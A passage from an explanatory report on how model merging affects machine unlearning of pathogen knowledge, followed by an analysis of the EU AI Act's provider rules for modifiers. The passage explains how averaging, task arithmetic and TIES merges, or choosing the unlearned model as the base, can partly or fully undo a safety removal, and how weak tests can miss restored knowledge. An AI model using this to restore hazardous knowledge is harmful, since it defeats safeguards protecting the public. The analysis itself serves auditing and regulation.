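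2. For each weight, add up the changes that survived. The sign of the total, plus or minus, is the elected sign.
3. Average only the changes that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros.
4. Multiply the result by λ, which is 1 by default, and add it to the base.

If both changes in the example survive trimming, they add up to +0.02, so the elected sign is plus and TIES raises the weight by the full 0.03.

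These methods also work on adapters if the maker first multiplies each adapter's two low-rank matrices together. Horoi and colleagues advise against merging the matrices separately because that can give poor results.

### Why the parents need a common ancestor

Averaging works only if the models between the two parents also work. To check this, a researcher moves in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measures the loss, or prediction error, along the way. The barrier is

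highest loss on the line − loss of the worse parent.

If the barrier is close to zero, the parents lie in a connected low-loss region, and their average should be a working model. Song and Zheng give a bound for two well-trained parents with the same pretrained ancestor:

loss of the average − average loss of the parents ≤ (K/8) × distance²,

where K measures how sharply the loss can curve. Fine-tunes of one base model are usually close enough for the bound to be tight, and their hidden units still match. Software can sometimes reorder the units of unrelated models to make them compatible, but even then their activations may not fit together well.

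*Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) reports that mixtures of two small language models failed at basic language tasks when the models had been pretrained separately and so had no common ancestor.

This requirement gives filtering some protection against merges. A filtered model trained from scratch usually has no unfiltered relative close enough to merge with. Siddiqui and colleagues found a high barrier between an image classifier and a version retrained without the forgotten pictures, although both started from the same random weights. Averaging a filtered language model with an unfiltered counterpart would probably produce a broken model.

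An unlearned model has the opposite problem. In the running example, M1 is at distance 1 from M0 and about 10 from M0-chat, so it should merge smoothly with both.

### What a merge does to the removal update

Let t be the task vector of M0-chat. Then M1 = M0 + u and M0-chat = M0 + t, and their average is

(M0 + u + M0 + t) / 2 = M0 + u/2 + t/2.

Averaging halves the removal update without any further training. It also halves the changes from M0-chat's training, as averaging usually does.

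Other settings can keep all of the removal update or none of it. In the table, c is again the share that remains.

| Merge | Result | c |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average of M1 and M0-chat | M0 + 0.5u + 0.5t | 0.5 |
| Average with 90 per cent M1 | M0 + 0.9u + 0.1t | 0.9 |
| Equal average of M1 and three fine-tunes of M0 | M0 + 0.25u + other changes | 0.25 |
| Task arithmetic from M0, λ = 0.4 | M0 + 0.4u + 0.4t | 0.4 |
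| Task arithmetic from M0, λ = 1 | M0 + u + t | 1 |
| Task arithmetic from M1, λ = 1 | M0 + t | 0 |

The last row shows why the choice of base matters. Merging software asks for a base model, and it need not be the parents' common ancestor. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes TIES merges in Mergekit, a popular merging library, that used one of the two parents as the base. If someone does this with M1, the task vector of M0-chat becomes

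(M0 + t) − (M0 + u) = t − u,

which includes an exact reversal of the removal. Adding it to M1 at full strength simply gives M0-chat. The maker may believe that M1 is the foundation of the merge and that the chat model is only an addition, and the page may say so.

The effect of TIES is harder to work out because it treats each weight differently. Suppose M0 is the base, the changes in u follow a bell curve, and u and t are large in unrelated places. Trimming sets four-fifths of the changes in u to zero, but the fifth it keeps are the largest and account for about 65 per cent of u's squared length. One in five of these kept changes is on a weight where a change from t was also kept. There, the merge nearly always takes the sign of t, because t is ten times as long as u. The other kept changes, about 52 per cent of u by squared length, enter the merge at full strength.

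The measure c is lower, at about 0.24. The merge takes all of t's change where u and t disagree but only about half of it where they agree, so the net effect of t is against the removal. With M1 as the base and the same trimming, c would be about 0.35. A low c is therefore weaker evidence of an uncleaned parent's share in a TIES merge than in an average.

### How much knowledge comes back

This arithmetic doesn't show how much pathogen knowledge the merge has, because a model's answers don't have to change in proportion to its weights. If they did, losing half of the update would give the merge a score of 45.5 per cent on WMDP-Bio, halfway between M1's 26 and M0's 65.

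There seems to be no published experiment that merges an unlearned language model with an uncleaned fine-tune of the same base and then tests for the removed knowledge. The closest is in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* by Cheng and Amiri (2026), who interpolated linearly between original language models and their unlearned versions. This amounts to merging M0 and M1 in varying proportions. The mixtures could behave much like the original model for much of the way, and strong forgetting began only after the weights had moved past some threshold.

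If M1 behaves like this and its threshold lies beyond the halfway point, an equal merge could score close to 65 per cent. The threshold probably differs between unlearning methods and subjects, so this experiment is not a sound basis for choosing a safe percentage of M1.

On a benchmark of books and news articles, the mixtures stopped reproducing text word for word before they lost knowledge of its contents. A test that checks only for copied passages could therefore pass a merge that retains that knowledge. *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) also tested mixtures along the straight line between the original and unlearned models, and found none that did better than the fully unlearned model.

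People also merge models to bring back lost abilities. *Model Merging* (2026) describes the common practice of averaging a fine-tune with its base to recover general skills that fine-tuning damaged. Someone who finds M1 slightly worse than M0 at following instructions might average the two, which would give M0 + u/2. The recovered abilities could easily include the ones the developer meant to remove. *MergeBench* (2025), a comparison of merging methods, found that smaller values of λ preserve more of the base model's knowledge because they keep the merge closer to the base. That is normally an advantage, but here the base is M0, which still has the knowledge the developer meant to remove.

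Such recovery isn't guaranteed. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that merging the general model Qwen 2.5 with its programming version did not reduce forgetting, and suggests this was because the two had drifted unusually far apart. An unlearned model is often much closer to its original, so this exception gives little reassurance about M1.

Besides linking distance to resistance in their work on relearning, Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearned classifiers with some resistance tended to have a barrier between them and the original. Methods that failed badly under fine-tuning, such as SCRUB, left no barrier. Distance predicted resistance more reliably than the barrier did.

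This suggests that the removals that are easiest to undo by fine-tuning are also the easiest to undo by merging. An M1 with a shallow removal would merge with M0-chat into a working model, while a deeper removal would be more likely to produce a merge that works badly, which its maker would notice. A merge that works well is therefore slight evidence that the removal was shallow. The evidence comes from experiments on small image classifiers, which tested relearning, not merging with other people's fine-tunes.

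A developer could try to create a barrier on purpose. One method in the same study trains the unlearned model so that the midpoint between it and the original performs badly. An equal merge with M0 would produce exactly that midpoint. The method created a larger barrier than other methods, but it was less resistant to relearning than methods that moved the weights further away. A developer worried about merges would still have to test merges with M0's fine-tunes, because a barrier on the line to M0 might not extend to the line to M0-chat.

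### How quickly a behaviour fades

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied what happens in a merge to something that only one parent has learned. They used adapters trained on bad medical or financial advice. Each adapter gave bad advice on its own subject, which was the trained behaviour. It also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an emergent behaviour that nobody had trained directly.

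They mixed each adapter with a second one, scaled to the same size, in varying proportions. The table gives the share of the emergent behaviour that remained in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Share of the second adapter | Second adapter has the behaviour | Second adapter lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% |
| 20% | 91% | 62% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% |

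Half the adapter carried almost none of the emergent behaviour. The trained behaviour lasted somewhat longer, with 37 per cent left when the second adapter made up 40 per cent of the mixture. Across four harmful adapters and seven proportions, the emergent behaviour faded significantly faster than the trained behaviour in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly slower in none.

The choice of merging method also mattered. With 10 per cent of a harmless adapter in the mixture, a plain weighted average kept 85 per cent of the emergent behaviour in one comparison, while TIES kept only 48 per cent. The loss under TIES came mainly from combining the adapter's changes with another adapter's, rather than from trimming them. When Zhou and Rodolà kept only the largest quarter of an adapter's changes and mixed in nothing else, 74 per cent of the emergent behaviour and 86 per cent of the trained behaviour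 survived.

In the hypothetical merge, only M1 has learned not to show pathogen knowledge. If merging affects that learned behavior as it affected the harmful advice, an equal merge would keep almost none of the removal, which fits the threshold that Cheng and Amiri found. The knowledge wouldn't fade in the same way, because both parents inherited it from M0. The comparison is loose because unlearning differs from learning bad advice, and Zhou and Rodolà did not test merges of complete models.

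Their results also suggest that testers could wrongly conclude that a merge has preserved the unlearning. If the broader effects of unlearning fade first, a merge could still fail questions close to the text the developer used for unlearning, yet answer questions on neighbouring subjects. Nobody has tested this, but it is a good reason to use the second, unpublished set of questions.

For filtered models the same evidence is mostly reassuring. If someone merges a fine-tune of a filtered model that has picked up some pathogen biology with three that haven't, the new knowledge will probably weaken because it has only one source. Horoi and colleagues found that merging tends to lose the difficult examples that fine-tuned models had memorised and keep the easy ones. Merging is also unlikely to produce knowledge of a subject that none of the parent models has. In a separate experiment, Zhou and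 Rodolà trained an adapter on two tasks together, then tried to recreate the skill it had gained by merging two single-task adapters. The merges reached at most 12.6 per cent accuracy, against 23.7 for the jointly trained adapter.

That experiment doesn't show that combining separately tested adapters is safe in general, because the combination can produce unsafe behaviour that none of the adapters showed alone. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists shared adapters and merged weights among the main areas of risk after fine-tuning.

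### When merging helps removal

Merging can also remove knowledge. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, with little loss of fluency. This form of unlearning does not guarantee that anything was deleted.

Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, describe a method that does give a guarantee, if the developer plans for it. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each person's or organisation's data, then adds all the task vectors to the base. To delete the data of contributor k, the developer subtracts that contributor's task vector:

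θ_base + (τ₁ + … + τₙ) − τₖ.

This is exactly the model that would have resulted if contributor k had never taken part. In a test with the posts of 500 Twitter users, deleting all of them in this way took about 250 times less computing than retraining on the pooled data. The developer doesn't need to store the separate models, because repeating the same fine-tuning reproduces the task vector. That requires the original data, and software and hardware that give identical results each time.

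Plain merging of so many models reduces accuracy considerably, and more elaborate methods can break the guarantee. In TIES, every parent model helps determine the signs of the merged parameters, so removing one could change how TIES combines the others. Kuo and colleagues designed their method to set the signs before training begins.

None of this could have produced M1, because M0 learned about pathogens during its original training, along with everything else, so there is no separate component to subtract. The method suits a company that fine-tunes a model on customers' records and expects deletion requests.

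Merging can also balance two imperfect removals. In *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one adapter that forgot too much and another that forgot too little, then combined them with TIES. Their system came second among 26 teams in a competition on unlearning. In their own tests, the merge scored 0.806 on a combined measure of forgetting, privacy and general knowledge, while the two adapters scored 0.481 and 0.504. A linear merge of the same adapters did worse than either one, scoring 0.244.

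The system only partly succeeded. It scored 0.487 on the organisers' unpublished data, mainly because it did badly on the privacy measure. It also damaged unrelated knowledge. For example, it answered a question about the Eiffel Tower's location with a string of sixes.

Both adapters in that system had unlearned the same material from the same model. *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) instead merged adapters that had each unlearned a different target. A target stayed partly forgotten even when the merge left out its adapter, so the others must have contributed to forgetting it. But interference between adapters can also cancel a removal, or spread it to knowledge the model should keep.

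Two models that have had the same material removed don't always combine well. Cheng and Amiri found that models unlearned with the same method but different random choices were usually well connected. But when only one had seen the material in a planned order during unlearning, some models on the path between the two forgot noticeably less than either of them.

### When only some parents carry a removal claim

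Zhou and Rodolà conclude that an audit of one component describes the merge only if the other components already share the behaviour that the audit found. A removal claim does not carry over to a merge by majority, or in proportion to the cleaned parent's share. Checking the claim means tracing every parent back to a model with a known history.

| Parents | How to treat the merge |
|---|---|
| All are M1 or fine-tunes of M1 | As a fine-tune of M1. The whole update is normally present, but the knowledge may have returned. |
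| Each has unlearned pathogen knowledge separately | Test it. Averaging weakens each parent's own update. |
| Some descend from M1, others from M0 without the unlearning | Assume that the knowledge is present until a test shows otherwise. |
| All are fine-tunes of one filtered model, on text that someone checked | Repeat the filtering claim. |
| All are fine-tunes of one filtered model, but some used unchecked text or text on the subject | Test it. |
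| One has an unknown history | Assume that the knowledge is present until a test shows otherwise. |

The first row assumes a merging method that keeps what the parents have in common. Averaging does this because every parent contains u in full. TIES with M0 as the base would trim u even if all the parents came from M1, so the maker should use M1 as the base.

The merge in the invented example belongs in the third row. Its page should name both parents and their revisions, the method, the proportions and the base, because a reader needs these details to work out how much of the removal update is left. The maker should also say that M1's removal claim doesn't cover the merge. A low score on WMDP-Bio would justify a new claim about the merge, provided the results from MMLU and the brief fine-tuning test give no reason to doubt it.

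If the score is high, the maker may be able to keep M0-chat's conversational skill without giving up half the removal. Subtracting M0 from M0-chat leaves only the chat training, t, and adding that to M1 gives

M1 + (M0-chat − M0) = M0 + u + t.

Ilharco and colleagues combined pairs of image-recognition task vectors in much this way, tuning λ. The merged models kept 98.9 per cent of the specialised models' accuracy on average. The chat training could still expose the suppressed knowledge, just as an adapter trained on M0 might, so the new merge needs the same tests as the old one.

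## Deciding whether a modifier has become a provider under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts most of the legal duties for a general-purpose AI model on its provider. Someone who changes another developer's model can become the provider of the changed version, but the Act doesn't specify how large the change must be. Recital 97, part of the explanatory text before the articles, mentions only that people may modify or fine-tune such models "into new models". *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) combines this recital with the definition of a provider and concludes that placing a modified model on the market may make the modifier a provider, but that it is uncertain how much change is needed.

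The Act can also be read to mean that no modifier of a model ever becomes a provider. Article 25, which moves responsibility along the supply chain, covers modified high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, and doesn't mention modified models. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, concede that nobody can rule out this reading, but they think it is weak. They imagine an organisation that fine-tunes one of the most powerful models on hate speech. If only original developers could be providers, nobody would have to assess the risks of the resulting model.

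The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill much of this gap. The Commission approved a draft in July 2025 and adopted the final text, C(2025) 7719, that November. Paragraphs 57 to 68 cover modifiers (60 to 71 in the July draft). BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a University of Trento summary of the adopted text, gives the same test and thresholds as the draft. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

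The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still seem to be current, as their download page listed no later version in May 2026. The Act's first substantive amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to the definitions that matter here. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

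### Is the model general-purpose?

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that does many different kinds of task well and that companies can build into a variety of products. Since generality is hard to measure, the Commission uses an indicative criterion (paragraph 17). The model must be able to generate language, or images or video from text, and its training must have taken more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. For many language models the annex allows an approximation:

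training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 arises because each token takes about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the software works out how to adjust the weights. For M0 this gives

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP,

which is about seven times the criterion. M0 is almost certainly a general-purpose model.

The criterion has exceptions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and a model below the criterion can be if its abilities are unusually broad. By the same formula, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP each, less than a quarter of the criterion, so someone who modifies one of them probably doesn't become a provider. Hacker and Holweg report that the AI Office first proposed a limit of 10²² FLOP, which would have included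 these models. The Commission raised it after deciding that small research models from non-commercial groups were unrepresentative.

A modifier might also narrow a model so much that it stops being general-purpose. The woman's fine-tune of M1 isn't that narrow. She trained it on history lessons and quizzes, but it can presumably still write letters, translate and answer questions about other subjects.

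The Act has a higher category for models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model belongs there if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. M0's training compute is about one-fourteenth of that.

### Was it placed on the EU market?

A provider develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Placing on the market means making the model available there for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

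The Commission's broad list of examples includes uploading a model to a public hub for download and building it into a chatbot or a mobile app. The provider of an uploaded model is the developer who uploaded it, not the hub that stores it. This applies whether or not the developer is in the EU.

The phrase "in the course of a commercial activity" matters most for individuals. A company that uploads a free fine-tune to attract customers is clearly engaged in commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a single model for other enthusiasts can reasonably argue that she isn't, although the Commission insists on judging each case separately. If the woman in the example made the model as part of her job at a tutoring company, she can't make that argument.

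The Commission also treats a model as placed on the market when a company uses it only internally, if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that models they never release publicly may still fall under the Act. A company that runs its fine-tune of M1 on its own servers to write lessons for paying schools could therefore have placed it on the market.

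The Act's exemption for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research doesn't cover publishing a model for anyone to use. The Act also exempts many AI systems released under open-source licences. A system is the finished product, with a user interface for example, and the exemption doesn't cover the model inside it. An open-source licence can spare a model's provider some duties, but they are still a provider.

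A company can also become a provider without changing the model. If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use on the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider. Anyone building on M1 should check its licence for such an exclusion.

Some lawyers think a company may become a model's provider just by putting its name on it. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company should become the provider if it uses its own brand, because the brand leads customers to trust the model. In their view, a company could avoid this by choosing a fantasy name, such as "UnicornGPT". The law firm Orrick also suggests, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), that responsibility may move to a modifier who markets the model under its own name. But a Hugging Face identifier always begins with the uploader's account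 name. If that counted as branding, nearly every company that uploaded a light fine-tune would be a provider, and the Commission's guidelines rule that out by requiring a significant change.

### Who changed it, and who controls the weights?

The rules on modifiers apply only to someone who is distinct from the original provider and is not acting on its behalf (paragraph 57). If the developer of M0 pays a contractor to fine-tune it, the developer is still the provider of the result.

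The original provider's changes to a model don't legally create a new model, however large they are. The Commission counts everything the provider does to a model from the start of its main training run, including compressing it or merging versions of it, as part of the same model's lifecycle. M0 and M1 are therefore legally the same model, although one scores 65 per cent on WMDP-Bio and the other 26.

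When a developer offers fine-tuning as an online service, it can be unclear who modified the model. The customer supplies the text, but the developer runs the training and keeps the resulting weights. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in such cases. With open weights the answer is usually clear, because the modifier has their own copy of the model and changes it themselves.

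The adapter is harder to classify, and the Commission's rules on modifiers don't mention adapters. The man controls the adapter's weights but not anyone's copy of M1, and he never supplied the two together. A user who combines the files at home has placed nothing on the market. If a company ships M1 with the adapter in a product, it has chosen and supplied the modified model, so it is a more natural candidate for provider than the man who trained the adapter.

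### A significant change is the test

Under paragraph 59, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification makes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". A significant change in any one of these is enough. The Commission borrows the idea from the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes meant to alter its original performance, purpose or type.

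Paragraph 60 then gives an indication of when this has happened: the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For M0 and M1 the line is at

7.2 × 10²³ / 3 = 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 6 × 8 billion = 4.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, so a modifier would need to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the compute threshold. The unlearning that produced M1 added too little compute to affect that token count.

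| Further training of M1 | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the one-third criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million tokens, as in the woman's fine-tune | 9.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1/250,000 |
| 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1/50,000 |
| 300 million tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | about 1/17,000 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²² | 1/5 |
| 6 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1.2 |

The figures are upper limits for adapters. Training an adapter on 100 million tokens takes about two-thirds as much compute as full fine-tuning, because the software doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights.

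The annex also lets modifiers estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of processors, the time in seconds, the peak speed and the average share of that speed actually used. One of the Commission's worked examples uses a processor with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. On this processor, fine-tuning M1 on 100 million tokens would take less than three hours. Reaching the one-third criterion would take about 135,000 hours, or three months on 64 such processors. An estimate by either method is acceptable if the modifier believes it is accurate to within 30 per cent.

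### When the original compute is unknown

Many developers don't publish how many tokens they used. If a modifier can't be expected to know the original compute and can't estimate it, paragraph 61 substitutes a fixed figure:

- for a model with systemic risk, a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- for any other general-purpose model, a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

These fallbacks are usually stricter than the real criterion because they assume that the original model only just qualified for its category. If nobody outside the company knew M0's token count, the threshold for its modifiers would fall from 5 trillion tokens to about 700 billion. Modifiers can therefore become providers at a lower token count when the developer doesn't disclose this figure, though hardly any fine-tune comes near even the lower threshold.

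### Why the Commission chose a third

The Commission expects a modification of this size to produce a significant change (paragraph 62). Such a modification probably also uses a lot of data, so it makes sense to ask the modifier for a copyright policy and a summary of that data. For models with systemic risk, the Commission adds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change that risk.

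The criterion is a fraction rather than a fixed amount so that it treats large and small models alike (paragraph 63). Training on the same text takes ten times as much compute for a model with ten times as many parameters, so under a fixed limit, training on the same documents could make someone a provider if the model was large but not if it was small.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the one-third criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking" (paragraph 64). It may change its approach as technology and the market develop.

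The guidelines also don't specify whether separate modifications count together. Orrick points out that one company might modify a model repeatedly and pass the one-third threshold only in total, and advises companies to keep a running total. A similar problem arises when different people modify a model in turn. If ten people each trained the previous person's model on 600 billion tokens, the last model would have had 6 trillion tokens of further training, although no single person had come close to the threshold.

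### Merges in the compute rules

Averaging M1 and M0-chat takes one addition and one multiplication per weight, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations. Training M1 on a single token takes three times as much. Yet under paragraph 118 of the annex, if someone creates a model by combining weights, the compute used to train those weights counts towards the new model's cumulative training compute. There are two ways to apply this rule to the one-third criterion.

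On a narrow reading, merging uses almost no compute, so the compute criterion never makes the maker of a merge a provider. The wording supports this reading, because paragraph 60 refers to the compute used for the modification, and the modification here is only the averaging. For models without systemic risk, paragraph 115 defines training compute as compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Cumulative compute, covered in paragraph 118, is used to decide whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP and so presents systemic risk.

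On a broad reading, when someone merges M0-chat into M1, the training that produced M0-chat counts as part of the modification. The annex is meant to help people apply all the guidelines' compute thresholds, including the one for modifiers. This reading is stronger for a model with systemic risk, because paragraph 115 defines training compute for such a model as the cumulative amount.

The broad reading also needs a rule for models with shared ancestry. M0-chat includes all of M0's training compute, which is three times the criterion. If all of it counted, anyone who averaged M1 with a fine-tune of M0 would become a provider, even if the fine-tuning had used only a thousand tokens. Counting only the training that M1 hasn't already had would be more sensible. If M0-chat had 1 billion tokens of chat training, that would add 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/5,000 of the criterion, and the maker of the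 merge wouldn't be a provider on either reading.

The readings give different results if a parent has had much separate training. Suppose a company trains M0 on another 6 trillion tokens of legal text and publishes the result, and a student averages that model with M1. The student meets the criterion on the broad reading but not on the narrow one, under which the student has used almost no compute. The narrow reading fits the Commission's reasons better in one respect, since the student has no access to the legal text and couldn't summarise it. But the merged model may well differ significantly from M1, in which case the student could still be a provider under paragraph 59.

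### Can a small change be significant?

The woman's case raises the same problem without the complications of a merge. Suppose her fine-tune scores 45 per cent on WMDP-Bio, up from 26 per cent for M1, after training that used 1/250,000 of the compute specified in the criterion. The question is whether she significantly changed the model's capabilities.

Under the guidelines, a modifier could become a provider without meeting the one-third compute criterion. Paragraph 59 refers to the effect of a modification, not its size, and paragraph 60 calls the criterion only "indicative". The Commission uses the same word for the 10²³ criterion and expressly allows exceptions to it in both directions. Orrick also concludes that factors other than compute could make a change significant.

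The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. This wording makes the threshold almost a condition rather than an indication. The Commission adds that most fine-tuning will therefore bring no provider duties. Its policy page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, likewise contrasts significant modifications with "minor changes" but defines neither.

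If the guidelines and the FAQ conflict, the guidelines should prevail, because the Commission formally adopted them and the FAQ only explains them. But the FAQ is good evidence of how the Commission expects to apply its rules. A modifier who used a tiny amount of compute would have a strong complaint if the AI Office treated her as a provider despite the assurance in the FAQ.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) discuss a case close to the woman's in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission's research service. They suggest judging a modified model by how far its behaviour differs from the original's, measured directly or estimated from things like compute and data. They say that fine-tuning a model to become highly proficient in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge, or to forget that knowledge,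 might affect whether it counts as a model with systemic risk. But they see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a new one, and they leave the threshold to policymakers.

The result of direct measurement also depends on whether the tester averages abilities or reports them separately. A 19-point rise in pathogen knowledge would move an average of fifty abilities by less than half a point, but if reported separately, it would probably be the largest change in the model.

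Hacker and Holweg argue more firmly that a small change can be enough to make a modifier a provider. They say it is "technically incorrect" to assume that fine-tuning on a small dataset is insubstantial, since even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. They would keep the one-third criterion but add "consequence scanning", a structured assessment of the harm a modification might cause. If the scan revealed a major risk, the modifier would become a provider, however little compute they had used. Hacker and Holweg list biochemical risks among those that could make a change substantial.

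The proposal would work well for a modifier who trained M1 on virology papers, but it might miss the woman who used history quizzes. In the proposal's examples, the scan mainly checks the content of the new data, so ordinary industrial data usually passes and hate speech doesn't. Her quizzes would look harmless, but training on harmless text can restore suppressed knowledge. The scan would catch this only if it included a test of the finished model.

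### The case for a high threshold

A high compute threshold has advantages. A modifier can quickly calculate her compute from the model's size and the number of tokens, whereas she would need a range of tests, and the skill to interpret them, to find out whether any capability has changed significantly. Hacker and Holweg accept that many small companies lack the capacity for such testing, and they think a threshold as high as a third is justifiable if consequence scanning accompanies it. They also observe that the legislators confined Article 25 to high-risk systems, which suggests that the legislators meant the duties for general-purpose models to fall mainly on original developers.

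Another problem with a low threshold is that the word "change" covers losses as well as gains. If restoring pathogen knowledge to M1 is a significant change, removing it from M0 presumably is too. An outside researcher who published an unlearned copy of M0 in the course of a commercial activity could become its provider for trying to make it safer. The Commission could avoid this by counting only changes that increase risk, but paragraph 59 contains no such limit.

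The outcome also depends on which version the Commission compares the woman's model with. Her fine-tune contains much more knowledge about pathogens than M1, but less than M0. Because M0 and M1 are legally one model, she could argue that she added nothing the original provider's model lacked. The obvious reply is that she modified M1, and that people chose her version because it could do things M1 couldn't. The guidelines don't cover a model whose versions differ this much, so either argument might succeed.

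The strongest argument for leaving responsibility for small changes with the original developer comes from the Commission's reasoning about large ones. When someone very heavily modifies a systemic-risk model, the Commission shifts responsibility to them, partly because the original provider can't foresee how the changes will affect risk. But a developer who releases an unlearned model can easily foresee that someone will fine-tune it on ordinary text, and published experiments show that this often brings the knowledge back. Predicting the exact effect is harder. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that limits in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon. Still, a developer can run typical fine-tunes before release and measure what knowledge returns.

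The Commission probably wouldn't treat the woman as a provider today, because M1 is far below the level for systemic risk, M0, which has the same knowledge, is still freely available, and she used negligible compute. The answer would be less certain for someone who deliberately restored dangerous knowledge to a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, since even a modification that used little compute might significantly change the systemic risk. That person would have difficulty relying on the FAQ alone. Modifiers whose status might be questioned should record the tokens and compute they used, along with test scores from before and after the change.

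## What each party owes, and where nobody is responsible

Whether the woman counts as a provider matters only because providers have duties. For a model like M1, those duties are lighter than one might expect, and no article of the AI Act requires anyone to remove dangerous knowledge from such a model.

### Does the Act require anyone to remove knowledge?

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended in July 2026, sets four main duties for every provider of a general-purpose AI model:

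- keep technical documentation for the authorities, including the results of the model's evaluation
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content.

A provider could do all this for a model that answers every question on WMDP-Bio correctly.

The copyright duty comes closest to requiring removal. EU law lets rights holders opt their works out of text and data mining, and the provider must identify and respect those opt-outs, in practice by filtering the works from the training data. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so this duty doesn't cover knowledge about pathogens.

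The European Commission mentions unlearning in its guidelines as part of an exemption for models released before 2 August 2025. Their providers don't have to carry out retraining or unlearning if this is impossible for actions already taken, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify such cases in their copyright policy and training summary. The exemption is weak evidence that the Commission expects unlearning when none of these conditions applies, and any such expectation would concern only copyright.

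The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that providers can follow to demonstrate compliance. Those who sign its copyright chapter promise proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training texts. Unlearning a newspaper's articles could be one such safeguard, though for a hosted model an output filter might work just as well.

*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks. Removing pathogen knowledge is one way to mitigate a risk, but the provider may choose another.

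Removing knowledge doesn't exempt a provider from these duties either. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it presents no systemic risk, but the Commission doesn't accept existing or planned mitigations as a reason. A developer who removed pathogen knowledge from such a model would therefore still have to assess the risk.

### The legal weight of a removal claim

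Nobody has to remove the knowledge, so claiming to have removed it is voluntary. The claim's legal effect depends on where the provider makes it. In technical documentation, it is an evaluation result, which the provider must keep up to date. In the information for companies that build on the model, it describes a limitation.

Many open-weight developers don't owe either document, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. Article 53 exempts providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on its use, unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission expects the information on use to cover the model's capabilities and limitations, so a developer who published a badly false removal claim might lose the exemption, though nobody seems to have tested that argument.

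The claim has greater legal consequences once the developer repeats it to the Commission. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider who intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article doesn't specifically penalise a false statement on a hub page, although other EU laws restrict misleading statements to customers.

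None of this helps someone who relied on the claim for a derivative, because an accurate claim about M1 stays true regardless of how the fine-tune scores.

### Providers, modifiers and the jump between them

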